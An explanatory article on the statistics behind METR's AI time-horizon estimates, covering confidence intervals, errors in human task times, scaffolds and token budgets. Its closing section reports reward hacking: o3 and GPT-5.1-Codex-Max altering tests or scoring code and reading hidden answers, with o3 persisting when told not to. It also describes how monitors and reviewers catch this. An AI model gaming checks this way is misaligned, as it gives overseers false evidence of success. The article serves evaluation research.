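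With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, and the model with the longer horizon has the higher predicted success rate at every task length. This change lowers Claude Opus 4.6's estimate the most. Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours for it, down from 12.

A shared slope also changes how some models compare. In the figures tdo collected, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 1.5 times as long as o3's (137 minutes against 92), but its 80% horizon was only 1.25 times as long (25 minutes against 20). Taken at face value, the two curves imply that the success rate rose from 80% with o3 to 83% with GPT-5 on 20-minute tasks, and from 18% to 26% on eight-hour tasks. If differences in slope are mostly noise, these figures don't support the conclusion that OpenAI made its model better at long projects without making it much more reliable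 on short ones.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

All the logistic versions also assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their reanalysis and instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from METR's results.

Their simpler model replaces the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments, which can bend to fit the results but never slopes downwards. Their fuller model combines the spline with item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its human time suggests, and allows tasks from the same family to be unusually hard or easy together. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to have the same outcome. Both models use one slope for all AIs.

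To compare their two models with a straight line, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of error with three ways of weighting tasks and families. Both models beat the straight line on all 12. The straight-line version was a fairly demanding standard, because it had beaten METR's original fit on 11 of the 12.

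The fitted spline is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a typical 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder than a typical 3-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The time contractors spent reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that these activities often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. This overhead lengthens a task's human time without making the work itself harder. Nobody has tested this explanation.

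The flat stretch mostly affects older models. The improvement in prediction came largely from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For most models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models, all three success curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore gives little reason to revise the figures for GPT-5 or its successors. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that human time predicts AI success well across the whole suite.

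METR's published figures are an even better measure of ability than of time. The fuller model gives each AI an ability score, not expressed in minutes, based on its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). The new model's own horizons match METR's less closely. METR's straight line does not account for the flat stretch, so its figures for the older models track overall ability rather than the task length at which those models succeed half the time. Each doubling on METR's chart is therefore a nearly equal step in ability, but some of the labels in minutes are wrong.

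Equal steps in ability need not be equally important. Each step is a fixed change in the odds of success on each task, and the practical value of that change depends on the task. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark data may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. Lewis also points out that for tasks like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter far less. Measuring ability in human time at least gives the scale a meaning outside the test, unlike an abstract ability score.

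It is unclear how well the straight line works for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had data only for tasks of up to about 30 hours and see no reason why the relationship should stay the same beyond that. It could flatten again or become steeper, and checks that assume a straight line would not detect either change. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever someone extends the method to longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did with TH2 the following month.

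## Why the confidence intervals are wide

An evaluation involves roughly 1,000 attempts at tasks, yet METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 on TH1 runs from 68 to 281 minutes, about half to twice the point estimate of 138. METR's Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, complained in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of these figures. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, and Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

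### The bootstrap, step by step

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with other data by drawing many new samples from the data at hand. It draws with replacement, so the same item can turn up several times in a sample or not at all. METR does this at three levels, which is why the bootstrap is called hierarchical. As METR's Alexander Barry describes it, the procedure for one model is:

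1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the suite, about 80 at present. A typical sample lacks around 37% of the original families and contains others two or more times.
2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of these tasks, draw from the model's recorded attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the success curve to the new sample and read off the 50% horizon.
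5. Start again from the first step.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, getting one horizon each time. The 95% interval is the range of the horizons left after discarding the 250 shortest and the 250 longest.

The bootstrap samples task families first because an agent's results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated. One HCAST family, for example, consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can fill a five-by-five grid can probably fill a three-by-three one, so the second success adds little information. Sampling every task separately would treat the two successes as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

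The interval therefore estimates how far the horizon might move if METR assembled an entirely new suite in the same way. It is much wider than the range expected from retesting the model on the same tasks. The limits are also a little uncertain. In January 2026 METR gave the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 as 20 hours and 25 minutes in one note and 21 hours and 8 minutes in another, though the point estimate was the same in both. Random variation in the resampling may explain the whole difference.

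### Why more attempts would help little

When an agent passes all six of its runs on a task, or fails all six, step 3 changes nothing, because resampling identical results gives the same results. Nguyen and Fithian found such unanimous results for 83% of agent-task pairs, so most of the variation between bootstrap samples has to come from the first two steps.

A short calculation shows how little further attempts would add. Take n unrelated tasks of similar length, each attempted m times. The variance of the agent's average success rate is

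(V + W/m) / n

where V is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are coin flips, V is 1/6 and W is 1/12. With six attempts per task, the expression in brackets is 0.181. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 0.167, which would shrink the margin of error by 4%. Doubling the number of tasks would shrink it by 29%.

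The same numbers give a rough idea of where the factor of two comes from. With 30 unrelated tasks near the horizon, the success rate would have a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points. If the true rate is 65% instead of 50%, the odds of success are 1.86 instead of 1. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.83, and on a curve with that slope, the change in odds lengthens the horizon by a factor of 2.1. (The real fit also uses much shorter and longer tasks, so the match with GPT-5's interval is partly luck.)

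METR reran five models on the TH1 tasks with different testing software, which gives some direct evidence of how much the estimates vary between runs. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 fell 7%, from 289 minutes to 270, although the top of its confidence interval is more than ten times the bottom. The largest changes were about a third, for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of that may be due to the software. METR notes that its bootstrap overstates the variation between runs because it also allows for a change of tasks.

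Changing the tasks can have a much larger effect. Barry recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86 to 100% of the time on four of these machine learning tasks, compared with 0 to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

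Training on these tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on them, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization tasks. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A suite with four fewer optimization problems would have been equally reasonable and would have produced a very different headline estimate.

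### Comparing two models

GPT-5's interval on TH1 is 68 to 281 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is 81 to 411. Both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are similar, and METR can tell the models apart better than the large overlap between the intervals suggests.

According to Kwa and colleagues, tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, its horizon estimates are too long for every model, or too short if it picked hard ones. Models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models in the 2025 paper. An error that lengthens two models' horizons by the same proportion doesn't change which model is ahead.

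In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR recalculated its estimates after removing seven tasks that it considered problematic. The model's horizon rose by about 28%, from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage, so the ratio between the two models' horizons barely changed.

How much this helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, which cannot be determined from the published intervals because METR calculates each model's interval independently. The table shows what three assumed correlations would imply for the ratio of the two horizons, assuming normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale. The point estimates, 173 and 138 minutes, give a ratio of 1.25.

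| Assumed correlation of errors | 95% range for Codex-Max's horizon divided by GPT-5's | Chance that Codex-Max is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 to 3.7 | 66% |
| 0.73 | 0.71 to 2.2 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 to 1.8 | 89% |

So the ranking is more certain than the overlap suggests, but the range still includes a tie unless the correlation is above about 0.96. METR's statements differ in emphasis. Its November 2025 report calls the uncertainty in different measurements "highly correlated", while Kwa wrote two months later that the error bars for comparisons are only a bit smaller. Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

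A paired comparison would replace the assumed correlation with a measured one. For each bootstrap sample, METR would apply the same draw of families and tasks to both models, fit both curves and record the ratio of the horizons. The middle 95% of these ratios would be the interval for the comparison. The result would depend on the tasks where the models differ, because tasks that both always pass or both always fail give almost no information about which is better. Codex-Max's lead of 35 minutes would disappear in many of the samples if it came from two or three related tasks, but would remain in nearly all of them if it came from small gains across many families.

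METR used a simpler paired test to compare its old and new testing software, looking at each model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better on the old software, though the confidence intervals for their horizons would not have shown this. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old software (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 on the new (2.8 to 12.4), while o3's was 94 minutes (49 to 171) on the old and 78 (39 to 150) on the new. METR did not report a significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its horizon changed by a larger proportion than o3's, from 122 minutes to 164.

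### Why upper limits grow

For models up to GPT-5, the confidence interval extends about as far above the point estimate as below it, measured proportionally, but for stronger models it extends farther above.

| Model | Suite | Point estimate | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | TH1 | 94 min | 48 to 165 min | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 138 min | 68 to 281 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
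| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 173 min | 81 to 411 min | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 min | 110 to 1,268 min | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

An agent's successes on fairly long tasks rule out a short time horizon, but only its failures can rule out a very long one. A strong model fails few tasks, so there is little evidence to set the upper limit of its confidence interval. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

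If each of those five tasks were the only one in its family, a bootstrap sample would include them five times in total on average, but about 4% of samples would include them once or not at all. In those samples the model seems to handle nearly every task, so the fitted curve falls to 50% only at a much greater task length. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of samples exceed, so these samples largely determine it.

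No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation. A logistic curve that slopes downwards always reaches 50% somewhere, even if the suite has no tasks of that length. When Barry added simulated errors to the human times and fitted a curve without an assumed formula, the success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed above 50%, so there was no horizon to report.

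Claude Opus 4.6's flatter curve also widens its confidence interval. If a new sample of tasks doubled the odds of success at every task length, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.3 on GPT-5's curve and 3.2 on Claude Opus 4.6's, which has a slope of about 0.6.

More long tasks would narrow these intervals, as the 31 in TH1.1 did for Claude Opus 4.5. When a model fails very few tasks, METR can still set a lower limit on its horizon. The lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the 3 hours and 34 minutes that METR estimated for GPT-5 on the same suite. The upper limit depends more on the suite than on the model, and by May 2026 METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

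### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps each task's human completion time fixed, even when that time is only an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian count expert estimates for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, and the share is much higher among the long tasks that matter most for recent models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

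Barry estimated how large these errors are. For timed attempts, he measured the spread in times on tasks that several people had completed. For expert estimates, he used tasks that METR had estimated first and timed later. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. A task that one person finished in an hour could therefore have a true length of 20 minutes or three hours. Averaging reduces the error. By Barry's figures, the geometric mean of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

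Random errors like these don't cancel out at the top of the range, even though some tasks come out too long and others too short. If two tasks both really take 8 hours, an expert might put one at 4 hours and the other at 16. A model that solves the second gets credit for a 16-hour task, now among the longest in the suite, and if it fails the first, it is recorded as failing a 4-hour task. Both errors flatten the success curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon.

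To estimate the size of the effect, Barry used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more error to the data because the existing error can't be removed. He created 200 altered copies of the human times for each of several levels of added error, refitted the curves and measured how the horizons rose. He then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result was 7 hours and 38 minutes, 36% below the original figure. The estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

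The extrapolation is shaky, since when Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from none to a 150% increase. He thinks correcting for the errors could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything between 0 and 60%. When he gave all models the same slope, the correction for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 6%, and the corrected horizon was nearly the same, at 7 hours and 51 minutes. This supports the explanation that the errors work by flattening the curve.

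In a second, simpler check, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Shortening tasks is bound to lower the horizons somewhat, and Barry thinks several of these tasks do take eight hours or more. Some horizons still stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of the longest tasks can't be the main reason those horizons are so high.

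These corrections mostly leave the estimates inside METR's intervals, but move them much of the way to the limits. Removing the public tasks and applying the SIMEX correction puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is the lower limit of METR's interval.

### Failed human attempts

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler posted a reanalysis on LessWrong that included the uncertainty in human task completion times when estimating the time horizons. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because independent errors in about 200 human times partly average out and the choice of tasks already accounts for most of the width.

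An error shared by all the task times is more serious because it doesn't average out. If METR had hired people who were twice as fast, the measured task lengths and time horizons would all be halved, and the bootstrapped intervals would not reflect this. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction accounts for this kind of error by applying the usual spread between two people to all tasks at once.

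METR counts only successful attempts, which also introduces a shared error, this time in a known direction. Say three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one finishes in four, and the third gives up after six. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successes, about 2.8 hours. But the third person would have needed more than six hours. If they would have finished in eight, the geometric mean of all three times would be four hours. Survival analysis can use such incomplete attempts, just as medical researchers use data on patients who are still alive when a study ends. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

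This correction and Barry's shift the estimates in opposite directions because they address different faults in the same task times. Leaving out failures removes the slowest people from the record, which makes tasks look too short and horizons too low for models in general. Random error scatters the times both ways, but the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those that somebody overestimated, so horizons come out too high, mainly for the few models near the top of the suite.

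I wouldn't rely on the two corrections cancelling out. If the 28 to 47% correction applied to Claude Opus 4.6, multiplying it by Barry's would give a horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to METR's original 12. But METR had to estimate the length of most of the longest tasks, so it is unclear how far the 28 to 47% correction applies to them, and Barry's correction has a very wide range.

The size of the first correction also depends on why people failed. Contractors who quit because they could see that a task would take all day were probably slower than the rest, so a standard survival analysis would still underestimate the task's length. Other contractors failed because they lacked the right background, and counting their attempts would overestimate the length because the task takes longer for people without the relevant expertise. METR reports both kinds of failure.

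ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but he could not test for one bias. If stronger contractors tended to take on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons. Checking this requires data on which contractors attempted which tasks, and he has asked METR for it.

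## How scaffolds and token budgets change the result

METR measures each time horizon with one scaffold and one token budget, and it has to choose both. If it chooses poorly, the agent fails tasks that the same model could have completed. METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for the choice of scaffold or token budget.

### What a scaffold controls

The scaffold determines which tools the model has, such as a command line or a file editor, and how the agent chooses each action. METR uses two scaffolds for most of its measurements, ReAct and Triframe, and describes them in a February note (METR, 2026). ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one.

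OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are programming products with their own scaffolds. Codex's scaffold is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code's main agent also works in a loop but can start other agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

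A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. On a long task, the record of commands and results outgrows that window, and the scaffold has to shorten it. One common method, compaction, replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five versions of compaction with three models on long programming and research tasks. Two of the models had context windows of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and how early compaction began made no measurable difference to their results. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse when compaction began earlier, clearly on one benchmark and less clearly on a second. Agents can usually recover lost details because their files are still on disk. Instructions that exist only in the conversation are harder to recover,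 and on one benchmark the first summary left out about a third of the rules against cheating.

Some agents also get a reminder to submit their work when their token budget is nearly used up. Without it, an agent could find a good solution but run out of tokens before submitting it, and the attempt would count as a failure.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing on the small development set. The options it lists include Codex and Claude Code. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Two models on METR's chart may therefore have used different scaffolds. Using different scaffolds is reasonable if the aim is to see each model near its best, but part of the gap between two models may then come from their scaffolds.

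### METR's scaffolds against Codex and Claude Code

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's chart misses much of the recent progress because METR never tests models inside coding products such as Codex and Claude Code. METR uses Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that can run many scaffolds, but the post describes Inspect as METR's own scaffold and calls it almost certainly worse than those products. A reply under the post pointed out that METR had tested both products. METR first tried Claude Code in April 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement.

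The largest difference METR has reported came in November 2025, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had an estimated 50% horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's default scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the default, though by less. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for slightly different workflows, and METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold than the default one. It called the findings preliminary. For infrastructure reasons, it couldn't run these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as the main evaluation, but it expected the results to be reasonably comparable.

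A drop to a one-hour horizon would be surprising. On the success curve implied by its published horizons, the model would then succeed at about 31% of the tasks that take people 2 hours and 42 minutes, instead of 50%.

METR repeated the comparison in February 2026, using the TH1.1 tasks and newer versions of both products. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. METR added messages showing the agents how many tokens they had left, and inspected tasks where a product did far worse than the default scaffold. In some of these tasks, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. The November comparison may have had similar problems, but METR didn't report any.

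Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's scaffold, but the figure would usually need to be below 2.5% for the difference to be statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why products that work well for programmers have no advantage here. People usually check on these products as they work, whereas METR's agents have to finish alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more work, such as committing its changes to a code repository, although no user was there to accept. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers.

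METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better suited to the Codex scaffold. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. That still leaves room for a large effect, since doubling GPT-5's point estimate would bring it to about its upper confidence limit.

Other researchers have also mostly found small differences in success. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes a Shandong University study that ran five models on nearly 500 software tasks. Of the three scaffolds tested, the most elaborate and the most minimal had success rates that were equivalent to within five percentage points, while the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered which problems the agents solved about as often as rerunning the same setup did.

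Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was distinguishable from zero. An 8-point gain on tasks near GPT-5's horizon would lengthen that horizon by a factor of about 1.5. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks and found that they ranked the same in Claude Code, in their developers' own scaffolds and in the open-source OpenCode. The choice of scaffold mainly affected how much results varied between runs.

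*PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents have to train small language models, is a partial counterexample. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model in METR's November test, scored higher there in Codex than in OpenCode. Given this result and METR's own later comparison, the horizon of less than an hour probably reflects the particular tasks and the way METR connected Codex to them more than any general weakness of Codex as a scaffold for this model.

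Scaffolds differ far more in token use. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task. In *ShellBench* (2026), agents read an average of 500,000 tokens per run in Claude Code and 192,000 in Pi, a leaner scaffold. With the same token budget, an agent in a wasteful scaffold can take fewer steps.

### Token budgets

Agents use tokens quickly because the model typically processes the full history again before each action. An agent with a history of 50,000 tokens will use at least 5 million tokens over its next 100 actions.

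METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. This was partly because the interface to the model could not return several outputs to one request, which made the scaffold use more tokens per action. The model could therefore do less with those tokens than another model could have, and METR warns against comparing models' token use directly.

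METR checks whether a budget was large enough by plotting the horizon against the number of tokens used. For each point on the curve, such as 5 million tokens, it counts every run still unfinished by then as a failure and recalculates the horizon. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, the agent probably needed more tokens. A small jump just before the limit may only mean that the agent got its reminder and submitted what it had.

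The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that the models it had plotted were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets. In the February comparison, METR set the budget at 16 million tokens for GPT-5 and 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 in every scaffold. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. The repeated measurement is better evidence than the curves, which can't show how an agent would have performed with a larger budget than it was given. METR did not repeat the GPT-5 measurement with a larger budget in that comparison.

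A curve may also be flat because agents stop too soon. A run ends when the agent submits, even if it has used only a small part of its budget. METR thinks prompts that discourage agents from giving up early could moderately improve results in Codex and Claude Code.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models keep working on tasks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, compaction and up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. The chance to resubmit improved results on every benchmark. Larger budgets helped a lot in mathematics and on command-line tasks, but much less on some other benchmarks.

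AISI, where most of that team works, found a much stronger effect on time horizons in cybersecurity. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there was no obvious point at which to stop increasing it.

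METR probably saw so little gain for several reasons. AISI started from 2.5 million tokens, below the level where METR's curve flattened, so some of AISI's sevenfold increase may have come before 5 million tokens. In the cybersecurity tests that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed, agents also learned when they had succeeded, so they had a reason to continue after a wrong answer. And AISI included models from 2026, which gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

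AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own, and compared how long each takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A budget of 32 million tokens may have been ample for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but by this estimate it would cut off most attempts at tasks that take people a week.

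### From Vivaria to Inspect

For TH1.1, METR switched from Vivaria, software it built in 2023, to Inspect. METR reran five models on the TH1 tasks, and it also tested three of them on the new tasks in both systems. The table gives all the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | Significant on TH1 tasks | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
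| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | No | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | Yes | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | No | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | No | – | – |

The two significant results both favored Vivaria. METR takes them as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of its prompts, but doesn't know what made the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's change was larger but not significant. A few results on long tasks, which strongly influence the horizon, could explain this.

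METR also compared the two systems task by task. Success rates were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three, no more than one would expect by chance.

On the new set of 228 tasks, the differences almost disappeared, and o3 did slightly better in Inspect. This wasn't an independent check, because 155 of the tasks came from TH1, some with corrections. But with this much overlap, o3 should have scored lower in Inspect again if Inspect were generally worse for it. The drop on the TH1 tasks may have been partly chance, or may have depended on tasks that METR later corrected or removed.

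Differences between systems can come from the computing resources available to the agent rather than from the scaffold. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that these resources can shift an agent's benchmark score by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

### The size and direction of the error

Most of these effects, including the differences between Vivaria and Inspect, are small compared with the confidence intervals. Only AISI's budget experiment and the November result with Codex show larger effects, and neither is a clean test of METR's usual setup.

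Scaffold errors usually make the estimate too low, whereas sampling errors can push it in either direction. Weak elicitation means the setup fails to bring out what a model can do. For example, a missing tool or an early cutoff turns successes into failures, and very rarely the reverse. More tasks would not fix this, and the bootstrap can't detect it because every sample comes from the same setup. Choosing a scaffold that scored well by chance would make the estimate too high, but this is less likely because METR chooses on the development set.

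The error may also be larger for some models than for others, which would distort comparisons between them. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the horizon trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. But METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens, smaller than the budgets it gave the older GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The smaller budget probably had little effect on its estimate, judging by the repeat measurement in Claude Code.

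## Reward hacking and broken tasks

A program scores most attempts in METR's suite, and it can be wrong. An agent may pass without doing the task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, or fail because the task itself is faulty. Both errors were uncommon in METR's 2025 tests, but how METR handles them can change a time horizon estimate by hours.

Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring. The term comes from training, where a model receives a numerical reward for good results and may learn to get the reward without producing them. METR's tests give the model no reward, so METR treats cheating there as a habit the model probably learned in training on similar tasks. In its statement on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

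### Cheating by o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, the largest group of tasks in the suite. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, the machine learning research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. When it cheated, it typically altered the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of an answer that the scoring program used to check its work. METR saw similar results with the released version.

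METR gives several possible reasons for the gap between the two groups of tasks. Agents could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolds for them.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of the reward hacking. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. On one task, asking o3 to solve the problem the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still cheated in most runs. METR's human contractors, who earn bonuses for good results, have done something comparable only once as far as METR knows, though METR occasionally catches them cheating in simpler ways, such as starting the clock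 late.

### How METR finds the cheating

For o3, METR's staff began with RE-Bench runs that had suspiciously high scores. When these turned out to be hacks, they read every run in the same group of tasks and found many more attempts to cheat, many of which had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Checking for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where the maximum score is 1 and a successful hack looks like any other success, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Both methods raise many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

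METR compared two ways of detecting reward hacking, an AI monitor and a check for high scores, on RE-Bench runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found five hacks in total. Both methods caught two, only the monitor caught another two, and only the score check caught one. If the methods miss hacks independently, we can estimate from these counts that both missed about one more. The sample is tiny, and METR thinks it may be undercounting hacks substantially.

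Even a person reading the transcript can't always tell what counts as cheating. In one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored where it could access them and wrote code to read them. No answers were stored there, but METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the model seemed to have learned the behavior by cheating in training. Another task allows only a few kinds of operation, and models often used others. METR left that task out because it couldn't tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

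The model's private reasoning can help detect cheating. OpenAI ran a METR classifier on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 most suspicious examples and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning did discuss cheating, in terse but understandable language.

METR's current reviews still combine automatic flags with human judgment. Reviewers change a score only if the cheating is unambiguous and made the attempt look successful, in which case the attempt counts as a failure.

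This rule fits how METR measures task length, which is based on people doing the work as intended. An agent that finds the answer to an eight-hour problem in a file has not shown that it can do eight hours of work, and counting this as a success would make the horizon depend on how well METR hid the file.

### Fourteen runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the most detailed account of how the rule affects an estimate. A monitor based on GPT-5 screened 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench and flagged 27. Reviewers confirmed 14 of those as reward hacks, about 4% of all runs, and dismissed the other 13.

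Marking the 14 runs as failures lowered the model's 50% horizon from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to about 2 hours and 45 minutes. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval fell from 10 hours to 6.

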